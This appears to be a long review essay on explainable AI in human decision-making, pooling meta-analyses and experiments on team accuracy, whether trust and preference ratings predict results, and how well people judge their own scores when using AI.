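Work in human-aware planning shows how a machine could conform to a person's expectations without choosing a plan it rates as worse. *Expectation-Aware Planning* (2019) describes an agent that considers only the plans it rates as best and picks the one that needs the least explanation, so the person's expectations only break ties. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024) sets out a similar method. In the formula from Chakraborti and colleagues, the extra cost of such a plan is zero, so the choice no longer depends on α.

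For some decisions, the right answer depends partly on the user's preferences. In one of the decisions that Conlon and Schwardmann used, a person chooses how much of $2 to take now and how much to leave for a week at 2% interest. The best choice depends on how much the person minds waiting, so a machine that ignored this would give worse advice.

The reply works less well when a preference rests on a mistaken belief. The commander in the damaged building prefers a certain route because the old map shows it as clear. A robot that learned this preference from the commander's past choices would also learn the error, and the choices alone would not be enough to separate the two. A designer can rule this out only by checking the preferred solution against the facts before the machine adopts it, as Chakraborti and colleagues do by requiring that the robot be able to carry out every plan.

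That check guards against impossible plans but not inferior ones, and how the machine ranks plans depends on which drawbacks it counts. A program that counted only distance flown would treat controllers' habit of turning one aircraft behind the other as a waste of fuel. If the program also counted the monitoring that the habit saves, the habit might be the better solution.

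## Does the explained team beat the unaided person, and does the explanation add anything?

Experiments on conforming automation have rarely measured performance. But researchers have measured how well people perform with explained advice often enough for reviewers to pool the results. The pooled results address two easily confused questions: whether people do better with explained advice than alone, and whether the explanation adds anything to the advice.

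*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) made both comparisons using 27 articles on classification tasks, in which people choose from a fixed set of answers. The explanations were feature highlights, examples or counterfactuals. *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues, 2022) made the same comparisons using nine articles.

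Two larger reviews compare teams, with and without explanations, with unaided people and with the better of person and machine. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 measured differences from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, few of which used generative AI. Their *AutoAnalysis* of October 2026 covers 420 papers, all on generative AI. The table gives each average as Hedges' g, with its 95% confidence interval in brackets.

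| Review | Over unaided people | Over advice alone | Over the better of person and machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schemmer and colleagues, 2022 | 0.59 (0.39 to 0.79) | 0.07 (−0.15 to 0.30) | – |
| Haag, 2026 | 0.52 (0.28 to 0.76) | 0.09 (0.01 to 0.16) | – |
| Vaccaro and colleagues, 2024 | 0.64 (0.53 to 0.74) | – | −0.23 (−0.39 to −0.07) |
| *AutoAnalysis*, 2026 | 0.53 (0.45 to 0.61) | – | −0.35 (−0.52 to −0.18) |

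### The gain over unaided people

All four reviews find that people do better with the machine than without it, by half a standard deviation or a little more. If scores in both groups follow a bell curve with the same spread, a g of 0.53 means that the average aided person scores above about 70% of unaided people, compared with 50% if there were no effect. Haag's estimate, from 4,589 participants, is almost the same, so explained teams beat unaided people on average.

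Individual experiments vary widely around that average. Schemmer and colleagues calculated a prediction interval of −0.54 to 1.71, the range in which the true effect in a new experiment would probably fall, so some explained teams will probably do worse than people working alone. In the same data, teams that judged texts gained 0.72 over unaided people, while teams that judged tables of facts gained 0.01. But seven of the eight results for tables came from predicting whether defendants would reoffend or break the terms of their release, so the subject may matter more than the format.

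The true average may also be lower than the published one. In both reviews by Vaccaro and colleagues, smaller experiments reported larger gains over unaided people, which can happen when small studies with disappointing results go unpublished. Leaving out unusual experiments lowers the *AutoAnalysis* figure from 0.53 to 0.45, which is still a clear gain.

### What the explanation adds

The effect is far smaller when explained advice is compared with advice alone. Haag's estimate of 0.09, from 7,706 participants, puts the average person with an explanation above about 54% of people who had only the advice. In the experiments that Schemmer and colleagues pooled, accuracy typically had a standard deviation of about 10 percentage points. With that standard deviation, the explanation adds about one point to accuracy over advice alone, while explained advice adds about five over working unaided.

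Even that one point is doubtful. Haag checked the 33 studies for flaws that can distort a randomised trial, such as dropping participants after assigning them to groups, or not reporting how they were assigned. The estimated benefit of an explanation was 0.05 in studies with a low risk of bias, 0.11 in those that raised some concerns and 0.28 in those with a high risk. Without the high-risk studies, the average falls to 0.07, and its interval of −0.01 to 0.15 includes zero. The estimated gain over unaided people, by contrast, is 0.62 in the low-risk studies, which is higher than the overall average.

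The type of explanation made no clear difference. Highlights added 0.11 and examples 0.07, while counterfactuals subtracted 0.02. Differences of that size could easily arise by chance (p = 0.49). However, the estimates for examples and counterfactuals are uncertain by at least 0.2 either way, so the types may still differ. Haag suspects that what matters is how well an explanation fits the task.

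The earlier estimate by Schemmer and colleagues is similar but much less precise, because it rests on 11 comparisons with 999 participants. They also counted a confidence score as an explanation, while Haag counted advice with a confidence score as advice alone. This makes Haag's test of explanations harder in studies such as the one by Bansal and colleagues, where people already had the AI's confidence.

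Researchers would need about 1,900 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.09, but groups of 50 to 100 are common. A single experiment that finds no benefit is therefore compatible with both Haag's average and no effect, though it can still rule out a large benefit.

A few experiments differ sharply from the rest. When Haag removed five of the 68 comparisons of explained advice with advice alone, the average barely changed, but most of the variation between experiments disappeared. Explanations seem to add little in most settings, with occasional large gains or losses. One large gain came from the heatmap that gave factory workers inspecting circuit boards a quick way to check the machine's answer.

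### How the advice can do all the work

One experiment shows how an explained team can beat unaided people even if the explanations add nothing. Alufaisan, Marusich and colleagues (2020, *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*) had each participant judge, in 50 cases, whether someone earned more than a certain income, based on facts such as age, education and occupation. One group of 50 people worked alone, a second group saw an AI's answers, and a third group also saw a rule for each answer, naming the facts that were enough to produce it.

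In the averages that Schemmer and colleagues list, people working alone were right 64% of the time, people given the AI's answers 70%, and people given answers and explanations 73%. The nine-point gap between the first and last groups was clearly significant. But people given only the answers were already six points ahead of those working alone, and the other three points could be chance (p = 0.28). Without the answers-only group, an experimenter might have credited the explanations with all nine points.

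Both aided groups would have done even better by copying the AI, which was right about 84% of the time. The researchers drew a different random set of cases for each participant, so the AI was more accurate for some people than for others. This accuracy predicted people's own scores better than anything else the researchers examined, and seeing explanations made no significant difference.

On a second task, predicting whether defendants would reoffend, the three groups didn't differ significantly. (Schemmer and colleagues list the explained group as almost four points below the advice-only group there, which is hard to reconcile with the p-values above 0.75 in the original paper. Setting that entry to zero would roughly double their average for what explanations add, but the average would still be small.) Across the two tasks, 14 of the 200 people with an AI were more accurate than it was;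 ten had seen only its advice, and four had also seen explanations.

An explanation can improve a decision only if it contains something useful that the person doesn't already know. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) re-analyses two sets of experiments to estimate how much better an ideal decision-maker could do with people's own answers and the explanations than with people's answers alone. One task was to say whether a text was positive or negative, which most readers can already do without highlighted words. The explanations offered almost nothing extra there, so it is unsurprising that participants barely improved.

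All three kinds of explanation reliably improved people's decisions about whether a text was deceptive. People are poor at judging this by themselves, so an explanation has more to add. The paper recommends first testing people without explanations, then choosing explanations that fill the gaps in their knowledge.

### Explanations from generative AI

In *AutoAnalysis*, teams outperformed unaided people by a wider margin when the AI explained itself than when it didn't (p = 0.002). This seems to be a more favorable result for explanations than that of the 2024 review, which found they had no significant effect on either augmentation or synergy.

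The new result applies only to augmentation. Vaccaro and colleagues report no such link with synergy, but they were less likely to detect one because 54 experiments measured synergy, compared with 451 for augmentation. Even if an explanation is linked to a larger gain over unaided people, the team could still do worse than the machine alone, as Alufaisan and colleagues found in the income task.

The link with augmentation also comes from comparing different experiments. They were not randomly assigned to use an AI that explains itself, so those that did may have differed in other ways. Suppose a strong AI raises people's scores by 15 points and a weak one by 5, whether or not it gives reasons, and ten experiments use each kind. If eight of the strong AIs and two of the weak ones give reasons, the average gain is 13 points with explanations and 7 without, even though the explanations make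 no difference.

The machine's strength is a plausible cause, because whether the person or the AI did better alone was the strongest predictor of augmentation in *AutoAnalysis*. Other features of the experiments overlap too. Vaccaro and colleagues tested each feature separately, without correcting for the number of tests, and they describe the results as exploratory rather than causal.

The null result of 2024 has the same weakness, since differences between experiments can hide a real benefit as well as create a false one. For example, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) re-analysed those experiments in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* and found more favourable results for explanations when people were told after each case whether they had been right.

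Haag's comparison of explained advice with advice alone is better evidence about cause, because researchers assigned people to one or the other within each experiment. But highlights, examples and counterfactuals are very different from the paragraphs of reasoning that language models write, so the average of 0.09 may not apply to such paragraphs.

Experiments that randomly assigned people to see such reasoning have had conflicting results. In the small law-school experiment by Cohen and colleagues, a language model's rationales raised accuracy by 24 points. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* found a much smaller gain, and only when the advice was correct. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* found no improvement among 320 people who predicted someone's income or whether a student would pass a course.

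Differences between the tasks may explain some of this disagreement. A rationale for a law-school question can include a step in the argument that the reader missed, while a rationale for an income prediction mostly relies on facts already on the screen.

Cohen and colleagues also ran an experiment that showed people the AI's prediction first and its explanation afterwards. The explanation did not improve their accuracy. After seeing only the prediction, people were right in 64.8% of the cases where the AI was right and 33.7% of those where it was wrong. After seeing the explanation as well, they were right in 62.0% and 33.7%. However, they had already responded to the prediction by then, and may have been reluctant to change their answers again.

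### Stronger machines and the person's final say

Team performance depends far more on whether the person or the AI is better at the task than on whether the AI explains itself. In the 2024 review by Vaccaro and colleagues, teams outperformed both members by 0.46 when the person was better. When the AI was better, teams fell short of the AI alone by 0.54, but they also made the largest gain over unaided people, at 0.74. The person made the final decision in more than 95% of the systems reviewed.

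(The shortfall is larger for generative AI in *AutoAnalysis*, but the intervals for the two reviews overlap and the experiments differ, so this isn't good evidence that teams are falling further behind.)

The formula for team accuracy shows why a person with the final say finds it harder to improve on a more accurate machine. Suppose the person catches half of the machine's errors and gets those cases right. If the machine is right 80% of the time, this gains 10 cases in 100, so the person can reject up to 10 of the 80 correct answers before the team does worse than the machine alone. If the machine is right 95% of the time, the person gains 2.5 cases and can reject only 2.5 of the 95 correct answers.

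People don't reliably choose the better answer when they and an AI disagree. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) examined ten datasets on tasks such as diagnosing skin lesions and detecting fake videos. When people's first answer was wrong and the AI's was right, they switched to the AI's answer only 34% of the time. When their first answer was right and the AI's was wrong, they kept their own 80% of the time. People kept their first answer so often that the AI's corrections had little effect.

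*When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) examines seven studies in which clinicians made a diagnosis, saw an AI's and then made a final decision. The team beat both the clinicians alone and the AI alone in the three studies where clinicians were more accurate than the AI, but it did not beat the AI in the four where the AI was more accurate. Campagner and colleagues call this a "dominance trap" and suggest that a strong AI discourages people from correcting it.

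Their own counts instead indicate that clinicians lost accuracy mainly because they held on to their own mistakes. Across the four failures, clinicians who had started with the right diagnosis kept it 86% of the time when the AI was wrong, but those who had started with the wrong one switched to the AI's answer only 34% of the time when it was right.

*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) uses a mathematical model to show when it might be better not to combine a person with an AI. The two often rely on some of the same information, and the person may count it twice by treating the AI's agreement as fresh evidence. In the model, when they share a moderate amount of information, a weak AI's advice can make the person perform worse, so it is best to withhold that advice until the AI improves. When they share most of their information, giving advice is never the best option,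 and it is better for the person to work alone while the AI is weak and for the AI to work alone once it is strong enough.

Berger, Analytis and colleagues propose that a person and an AI each answer without seeing the other's answer. If they disagree, a second person who also hasn't seen the AI's answer breaks the tie. In simulations using answers people had already given, this method was on average 4.45 percentage points more accurate than letting one person decide with the AI's advice. It did better in 11 of 16 comparisons with explained advice and worse in three, all from a study of fake hotel reviews in which unaided people did little better than chance.

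This method needs a second person in 22% to 49% of cases, so part of its advantage comes from extra labour. It did about 12 points worse than ordinary advice when the AI was wrong, but better overall because the AI was usually right. It also doesn't make people useful alongside a much more accurate AI. If people are right 70% of the time, the AI 95%, and their errors are independent, the method is right about 89% of the time, which is less often than the AI alone.

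On accuracy alone, the case for giving a person the final say weakens as machines improve. But average accuracy counts all errors equally, and some are much worse than others. Vaccaro and colleagues cite radiology and bail, where a rare error can be extremely harmful. It may be worth including a person who makes the team slightly less accurate if that person prevents the worst mistakes. The pooled averages don't show whether people prevent them, so anyone who keeps a person for this reason needs to measure those mistakes separately.

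Responsibility is another reason to keep a human involved. Berger, Analytis and colleagues note that a human expert can be held legally and ethically responsible for a decision, but an algorithm can't, and that the European AI Act calls for human oversight of high-stakes uses. *Invisible Agents, Uninformed Patients* (2026), a paper on autonomous diagnostic systems in sub-Saharan Africa, argues that patients and clinicians must always be able to have a human professional review a system's output before anyone acts on it. The paper treats this as a basic standard for responsible use, however well the system performs.

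A right to request a review demands less than having a person decide every case, as in most of the pooled experiments. If reviews happen only on request, a reviewer's mistakes can affect only challenged cases. Explanations might help here even if they don't raise average accuracy, because a patient who knows the basis for a diagnosis may be able to point out a wrong or missing fact. Haag's review can't show whether explanations help in this way, since it counts only how many answers people got right.

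## Do ratings of trust and quality predict results?

To score people's decisions, researchers need many participants and a task with known right answers. A questionnaire is easier to run, because developers can just show users an explanation and ask how helpful it is, how much they trust the system, or which of two versions they prefer. These ratings can replace scores if people make better decisions with the version they rate higher.

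Ratings can predict which users will score well with a display without predicting which of two displays is better. Suppose the machine is usually right. With either display, the people who trust the machine most will tend to follow it most, and so score well. But the display that produces more trust on average may also make the machine's errors harder to notice, so a designer who relied on the ratings could choose the worse display.

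### The preferred explanation let more errors through

Buçinca, Lin and colleagues tested the shortcut directly in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020). They showed 24 photographs of meals to 102 people and asked whether fat made up at least a certain share of each meal's nutrients. Eighteen people worked alone, 19 saw the answers of a simulated AI that was right 75% of the time, and 65 saw its answers with explanations.

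For half of the photographs, the explanation was pictures of four other meals that the AI classed as similar. If the AI had mistaken churros with chocolate for sweet potato fries, the pictures showed fries. For the other half, the explanation was a list of the ingredients the AI had recognised. A list could also reveal a mistake, but only to someone who checked it against the photograph.

| | Pictures of similar meals | List of ingredients |
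|---|---|---|
| Average trust, out of 5 | 3.44 | 3.68 |
| People who preferred it | 37% | 63% |
| People who found it more helpful | 32% | 68% |
| Correct answers when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Correct answers when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |

People preferred the lists and trusted the AI more with them, but they corrected more of its mistakes with the pictures. They felt they understood the AI about equally well with both. A designer who relied on these ratings would have chosen the lists, even though people corrected fewer mistakes with them.

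The choice would have lowered overall accuracy only slightly, though. Because the AI was right three times in four, the rates in the table work out to 74% correct with the pictures and 73% with the lists. The lists' three-point lead on correct advice could be chance, but if it is real, the lists would give higher overall accuracy with any AI that is right more than about 83% of the time.

Trust and accuracy were both higher among people who saw either kind of explanation than among those who saw only the AI's answers. Trust ratings were 3.56 compared with 3.17, and accuracy was 74% compared with 68%. People without the AI were 46% accurate, about the same as guessing.

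Buçinca and colleagues repeated the experiment with almost the same design and got the same main results. They also cite a more extreme result from Lakkaraju and Bastani, who found that people trusted a biased model almost ten times as much when its explanations were misleading as when they revealed the bias.

### The favourite changed with the task

Researchers often test explanations on a proxy task, a simpler exercise that stands in for the real decision. In a common one, people predict the AI's answer. Buçinca and colleagues gave this task to 183 other people, using the same photographs and the same two kinds of explanation. Participants also saw how much fat each meal contained, so that the task would test their understanding of the AI rather than their knowledge of food.

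This time people favoured the pictures. They trusted the AI slightly more with them, and 62% said they would rather use that version to assess meals. They predicted the AI's answers correctly 64% of the time with either kind. People's preference in the proxy task was therefore the opposite of their preference when making real decisions, and nothing in the proxy results suggested that the pictures would help them catch errors.

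Buçinca and colleagues think the reversal comes from effort. Predicting the AI's answer requires working through the explanation, and participants found the lists more demanding. Someone making a real decision can accept the answer and skip the explanation. A list that nobody checks may still make the AI look knowledgeable, perhaps more so because it looks like hard work.

The researchers also asked 11 people to make the real decisions while thinking aloud. Eight preferred the pictures, as most people had in the proxy task. Having to talk may have made them examine explanations they would otherwise have skipped. But the group was small and consisted mostly of graduate students, whereas the main experiments used online workers. Many also said that errors were easier to spot with the pictures, yet agreed with wrong advice more often when it came with pictures. The extra effort of talking explains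 the change in preferences better than it explains this mismatch.

### Different levels of trust in the same robot

Edmonds, Gao and colleagues (2019), in *A tale of two explanations*, looked at whether the parts of a robot that make it succeed also make people trust it. They taught a robot to open medicine bottles from 64 demonstrations by people wearing a glove with force sensors. One part of its software learned which sequences of steps open a bottle, such as grasp, push, twist and pull. Another learned to choose the next action from the forces on the gripper.

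The robot tried to open each of five bottles 31 times using each part alone and using both together. It succeeded most often with both. Neither part did significantly better than the other overall, but the force model did better on a bottle that opens only when its lid is pinched at particular points.

The researchers then showed 150 people videos of the robot opening a bottle once and failing once. One group saw only the videos. The others also saw the robot's planned steps, a display of the forces on its gripper, both, or a written summary at the end. Participants rated from 0 to 100 how much they trusted the robot's ability to open a medicine bottle. People who saw the steps, with or without the forces, gave significantly higher ratings than people who saw only the videos. People who saw the forces alone or the summary did not.

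Edmonds and colleagues conclude that the parts of a robot that foster trust need not be those that make it perform well, but their evidence is weaker than it first appears. Seeing the steps raised trust significantly compared with no explanation, and seeing the forces did not, but the difference between the steps and forces groups was not significant. With 30 people in each group, the forces may have raised trust nearly as much as the steps. The combined system also scored highest on both success and trust, so a designer would not have had to choose between them.

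The experiment gives a better reason to be wary of ratings. All five groups watched the same robot succeed once and fail once, but some groups rated its ability higher because of what appeared beside the video. Ratings could therefore make one of two identical robots look more capable because its engineers chose a different display, although seeing a sensible plan may be some reason to expect a robot to succeed next time.

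Participants also predicted the robot's next action in a new video without any explanation. People who had read the summary did this better than people who had seen only the videos, even though they didn't trust the robot significantly more. Edmonds and colleagues treat accurate prediction as a second measure of trust. It seems closer to a measure of understanding, because a person can also correctly predict that a robot is about to fail. Nobody in the experiment worked with the robot, so the experiment can't show whether either measure predicts team performance.

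### How closely ratings and accuracy go together

A larger comparison measured ratings and accuracy in the same people. Silva, Schrum and colleagues (2022), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, asked 286 people multiple-choice questions about imaginary characters, such as what a person described in a short paragraph would probably do next. A virtual agent suggested an answer to each question and was wrong on five of the 14 main ones. Each participant saw one of seven kinds of explanation or none. Afterwards, participants filled in a questionnaire on how clear and useful the explanations were, which gave an explainability score, and another on trust.

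Ratings of trust and explainability were fairly closely correlated, at 0.56 (0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). The correlation between explainability and accuracy was only 0.15, and trust's correlation with accuracy was about the same.

If the scores roughly follow bell curves, these numbers mean that, of two participants picked at random, the one who rated the explanations higher will also have more trust about 70% of the time. That person will be the more accurate of the two only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

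Ratings did not predict which kind of explanation would be most useful, either. In the study by Silva and colleagues, people gave confidence scores the lowest average explainability rating (145 points) and counterfactuals the highest (177). Yet the kinds of explanation did not differ significantly in trust, in how often people followed the agent, or in accuracy. Each group had only about 36 people, so the study could have missed modest differences. Still, its results give designers no reason to expect that explanations people rate as clearer will lead to more right answers.

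In *Is Trust Correlated With Explainability in AI?*, Atf and Lewis (2025) pooled 90 studies of the link between explainability and trust. The average correlation was 0.196 (95% confidence interval 0.174 to 0.218). Squared, that means about 4% of the variation in trust is associated with explainability. If two people were picked at random, the one who found the system more explainable would also trust it more about 56% of the time.

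The studies behind that average differ widely. The spread that Atf and Lewis report implies true correlations from about 0 in some settings to nearly 0.4 in others. The 0.56 in the virtual agent experiment is higher still, perhaps partly because the same people filled in both questionnaires in one sitting, and someone in a generous mood will give higher scores on both.

These correlations give little support to the argument, sometimes made for explainable systems, that explanations lead to better decisions by building trust. If trust were the only route from explainability to accuracy, the correlation between the two would be roughly the product of the two links, 0.196 × 0.15, or about 0.03. Explanations can improve accuracy in other ways, as the heatmap did when it showed factory workers where to look, but in those cases trust ratings don't measure what caused the improvement.

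*AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (2026) also gives a theoretical reason to expect a weak link between ratings and results. In its mathematical model, the level of trust that makes a team most accurate depends on the circumstances and isn't always full trust, so higher ratings needn't mean better results. In its simulation, setting trust to a suitable level recovered about 2.6 points of accuracy with a strong AI and almost nothing with a weak one.

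### Giving drivers the explanations they like

If people don't always perform best with the explanations they like, a machine could try to track both preference and performance. Silva, Schrum and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Balancing Preference and Performance through Adaptive Personalized Explainability*, built such a system for a driving simulator. Participants directed a self-driving car through a city with hidden roadblocks. At each junction an agent recommended a direction, and about 30% of the time it recommended the opposite of the best one. It explained its advice with a sentence, a picture with the important regions highlighted, or a decision tree (a flow chart of true-or-false checks). Participants had learned beforehand that certain details in the explanations, such as a mention of the weather, indicated bad advice.

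In an initial study with 30 people, the sentences were the clear favourite, followed by the highlighted pictures and then the decision trees. The sentences also did well on most measures. People followed wrong advice less often with them than with highlighted pictures, and decided faster than with trees. But the trees, which people liked least, led to the fewest consecutive mistakes, perhaps because they helped people work out what had just gone wrong.

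Individual preferences predicted performance less well than the group's preferences did. For example, people who preferred highlighted pictures did not do best with them. However, with only thirty people divided among three favourites, the study could have missed a real link between preference and performance.

For the next study, Silva and colleagues had the agent choose an explanation at each junction. The agent recorded which kinds each driver complained about and which kinds came before that driver's wrong turns. From these records it calculated two sets of probabilities for choosing among the three kinds, one based on the driver's preferences and one on the driver's results. It then combined them:

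chance of showing a kind of explanation = λ × (its chance based on preferences) + (1 − λ) × (its chance based on results)

The weight λ came from a neural network that predicted where the driver would turn. If the network predicted a 90% chance that the driver would take the best turn, λ was 0.9 and the driver mostly got a favourite kind of explanation. If it predicted a 90% chance of a wrong turn, λ was 0.1 and the driver mostly got the kind that had worked best.

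Sixty people each drove with this balanced agent and with one of four alternatives, one of which considered only preferences. Drivers rated the preference-only agent higher than the balanced agent at the junctions, where they said whether they wanted to see more explanations of that kind. They also accepted more of its wrong advice and took longer routes with it. When they described after the drive how well each agent had suited them, they no longer favored the preference-only agent and, if anything, seemed to prefer the balanced one.

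Silva and colleagues suggest that drivers cared more about reaching the goal than about getting the explanations they had asked for. If so, the timing of ratings matters. Drivers who gave ratings at the end knew how the journey had gone, and their ratings matched the results better than those given on the spot. Each comparison had only about 15 people, so this result is worth following up but too uncertain to rely on yet.

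The balanced agent did about as well as one that always used sentences, so adapting to each driver may not help when developers already know the best kind of explanation. The balanced agent also needed information about the best turn at every junction to count the driver's mistakes, and a machine with that information could simply recommend the best turn.

### Less trust, same behaviour

Some designers want to lower trust, because people accept too much of what language models write. Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues (2026), in *PaperTrail*, built an interface that breaks a model's answer into separate claims and links each one to evidence in the source papers. It marks unsupported claims and shows what the answer omitted. Twenty-six researchers at NASA used it to edit a language model's draft about Mars missions, and edited another draft with an ordinary interface that only cited sources.

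Participants trusted the model less with PaperTrail (3.68 out of 7) than without it (4.22), but they edited its text about as much. On a scale from 0 (complete rewrite) to 1 (no edits), the averages were 0.75 with PaperTrail and 0.73 without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

With the ordinary interface, people who trusted the model more also edited less (a correlation of 0.57). With PaperTrail, the correlation was close to zero (0.06). PaperTrail didn't change how people worked, though a researcher who knew only the trust ratings would have expected it to.

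Time pressure may explain much of this. The instructions suggested about 20 minutes for each task, and more than half of the participants complained of too little time. The measure of reliance is also crude, because someone who checks a claim and finds it correct has no reason to edit it. One participant made no changes and spent the time questioning the model to verify its answers. Martin-Boyle and colleagues did not score the final texts for accuracy, so it is unknown whether the lower trust came with better work.

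The participants were rating the language model, not the interface, and they may have kept the text because they trusted PaperTrail to flag its faults. One kind of trust can't stand in for another, and *Same Team Label, Different Evidence* (2026), an audit of research on human–AI teams, argues that researchers should state whether they are asking about trust in the AI, in human colleagues, in the team or in the organisation that uses it.

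Amitai, Mirsky and Amir (2025) report what looks like the opposite result in *Gap the (Theory of) Mind*. People's impressions improved, but their scores did not. They analysed 279 people who played a game with an AI partner. The player walked to a work station, and the partner had to figure out which one and bring the right tool. Some players could see which stations the partner had not yet ruled out, either all the time or by pressing a button.

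This information made no significant difference to the number of steps, the time taken, the workload or satisfaction as measured by a questionnaire (p = 0.11 for satisfaction). The claim in the paper's subtitle that it improved how people perceived the collaboration is based on players' written comments, which ChatGPT sorted into themes and one of the researchers checked. Among players without the information, 36% described being confused by their partner, while 49% of those who always had it described deliberately trying to influence what the partner did. The players may well have thought about their partner differently, but this doesn't show that they rated the collaboration as better.

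Amitai and colleagues cite two studies that show this pattern more clearly, one by Pérez-D'Arpino and colleagues and one by Le Guillou and colleagues. In both, people trusted machines more when the machines communicated their intentions, but performance did not improve significantly.

Questionnaires may also miss changes in trust itself. In *Impact of explanation on trust of a novel mobile robot*, Rosenthal and Carter (2020) had people do a second task while they supervised a robot. The second task revealed changes in trust that people did not report in a survey. The robot's explanation affected trust at first, but the effect faded as people saw more trials. A rating from a single short session may therefore be a poor predictor of how people will regard a machine they use every day.

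### What to ask people and what to measure

Ratings sometimes agree with results. *Beyond Partner Diversity* (2026) describes a new training method for AI teammates that raised scores in a cooperative game. People also generally rated these teammates favourably for trust, satisfaction and how smoothly they worked together. Players can see when a teammate gets in the way less and helps them win, whereas someone who accepts a wrong answer about a plate of food gets no sign that it was wrong.

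The strongest argument for ratings is that people can ignore a machine they dislike. Participants in an experiment see the aid whether they want it or not, but workers may switch it off, as the paper mill operators did when they rejected automated controllers. In a hypothetical example, one aid adds 8 percentage points to accuracy when people use it, but they use it in only 30% of cases, so it adds 2.4 points overall. Another adds 4 points when used, but people use it in 80% of cases, so it adds 3.2 overall. A laboratory test would favour the first aid, although the second would improve accuracy more in practice.

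Buçinca and colleagues accept part of this argument. They say trust and preference may predict whether people intend to pay attention to an AI and follow its advice, and that researchers should collect ratings alongside measures of performance. Martin-Boyle and colleagues warn that people work around or abandon systems that demand too much checking. Their participants rated PaperTrail less usable than the ordinary interface, which is a reason to simplify it before anyone has to depend on it.

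But none of these experiments tracked whether people kept using the systems they had rated highly. Air traffic controllers' ratings of advice have the same limitation, since they came from short simulations. It is reasonable to assume that ratings predict adoption, and developers can check this after a system is introduced by counting how often people use it.

Asking people is often the most practical way to measure workload, since how tired or rushed they feel is part of what researchers want to know. An average can still mislead. Amitai and colleagues point out that their questionnaire could have missed brief moments of overload at critical points in the game.

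Ratings are enough to find out whether users can read a display or find it tiresome, and why they have stopped using it. They are also enough to choose between two displays that have produced equally good results. But they can't show that an explanation makes decisions more accurate or safer, and they aren't enough to choose between explanations when a missed error would do serious harm. Both purposes require results from the real task, with separate figures for the cases in which the machine was wrong.

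## Do people know how well they did with the machine?

Researchers can measure how far off people's estimates of their own score or working time are by comparing them with the actual figures. They can't do this with trust ratings, which have no correct value. These estimates also matter in practice because people use them to decide whether to recheck their work and whether an AI tool is worth using.

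Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024) had 246 people use AI to solve 20 logic problems from the American law school admission test. Participants scored about three points higher than a norm population but overestimated their own scores by about four. A second study, with 452 people, replicated the findings. A journal published the paper, *Performance and Metacognition Disconnect when Reasoning in Human-AI Interaction*, in 2026 as *AI makes you smarter but none the wiser*.

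Some of that error would probably have occurred without AI. On this kind of test, the people who do worst usually overestimate their scores the most, a pattern known as the Dunning–Kruger effect. The pattern disappeared when participants used AI, perhaps because people of different abilities get similar scores when they take many of their answers from the same AI. Participants with more technical knowledge of AI were more confident but judged their scores less accurately.

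### Overestimating a score and missing the mistakes

A person can misjudge their total score and still know which answers to doubt. Suppose Ana and Ben each get six of ten questions right but expect a score of eight. Ana gives each of her answers an 80% chance of being right. Ben is certain of the six that are right and gives each of the other four a 50% chance.

Ana and Ben both overestimate their scores by two, but Ben can recheck the four answers he doubts, while Ana doesn't know which of hers to recheck. If Ana learned that people usually overestimate by two, she could correct her estimate to six, but she still wouldn't know which answers were wrong. Psychologists call Ben's ability to tell which of his answers may be wrong metacognitive sensitivity, and they measure it by comparing people's confidence in their right answers with their confidence in their wrong ones.

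### What reasoning traces did to scores and estimates

*Explaining Too Much?* (Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues, 2026), by members of the same research group, tested whether seeing an AI's reasoning helps with either problem. The researchers gave 559 people ten law-school problems and a chat window. Participants had to consult the AI at least once per problem and could ask as many further questions as they liked. One group saw only the AI's answers, another saw a summary of its reasoning with each answer, and the third saw the full reasoning trace and had to press a button to reveal the answer. The researchers chose problems on which the AI was right exactly half the time.

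After each problem, participants rated their confidence from 0 to 100. At the end, they estimated how many of the ten problems they had solved correctly. They were promised an extra £0.40 if their estimate was exactly right.

| | Answer only | Full trace | Summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers, out of 10 | 6.18 | 5.46 | 6.11 |
| Participants' own estimate | 7.92 | 7.91 | 8.07 |
| Average overestimate | 1.74 | 2.44 | 1.96 |
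| Trust in the AI, from 1 to 5 | 3.61 | 3.80 | 3.83 |
| Interest and enjoyment, from −3 to 3 | 0.73 | 1.32 | 1.31 |
| Extra confidence in right answers, in points | 6.5 | 4.7 | 6.2 |

Summaries raised trust by about 0.3 standard deviations and enjoyment by 0.45, but did not change scores. People in the summary group took 59 minutes on average, compared with 43 for the answer-only group, though some of the extra time went on additional questions about the reasoning. Full traces raised trust and enjoyment by similar amounts, but lowered scores by 0.54 standard deviations, or about 0.7 of a question.

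All three groups scored higher than the AI, and all three overestimated their own scores. Their average estimates were almost identical, at about eight out of ten, but the group that saw the full trace scored lowest and so overestimated the most.

No group was much good at judging which of their answers were right. When a right and a wrong answer were picked at random from the same participant, the right one had the higher confidence rating only 56% to 59% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The groups didn't differ significantly on this measure. Participants' estimates of their scores were also barely related to their actual scores, with a correlation of 0.10 or less in every group.

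Fernandes and colleagues combined both kinds of error in a single score, the average squared gap between a person's confidence and the result, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower scores are better. The groups averaged between 0.29 and 0.34. A person who gave 50% confidence for every answer would have scored 0.25, however many they got right.

The comparison between summaries and bare answers is sound, because both groups used the language model GPT-5. The full-trace group used a smaller model, gpt-oss-20b, because GPT-5's full trace isn't available. Both models got five of the ten problems right, but their writing may have differed, and GPT-5 may have been better at answering follow-up questions. So the lower scores could be due to the model instead of the length of its reasoning. The result also seems at odds with the exam-problem experiment by Palod and colleagues,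 in which people who read a trace were somewhat better at judging the AI's answers than people who saw none.

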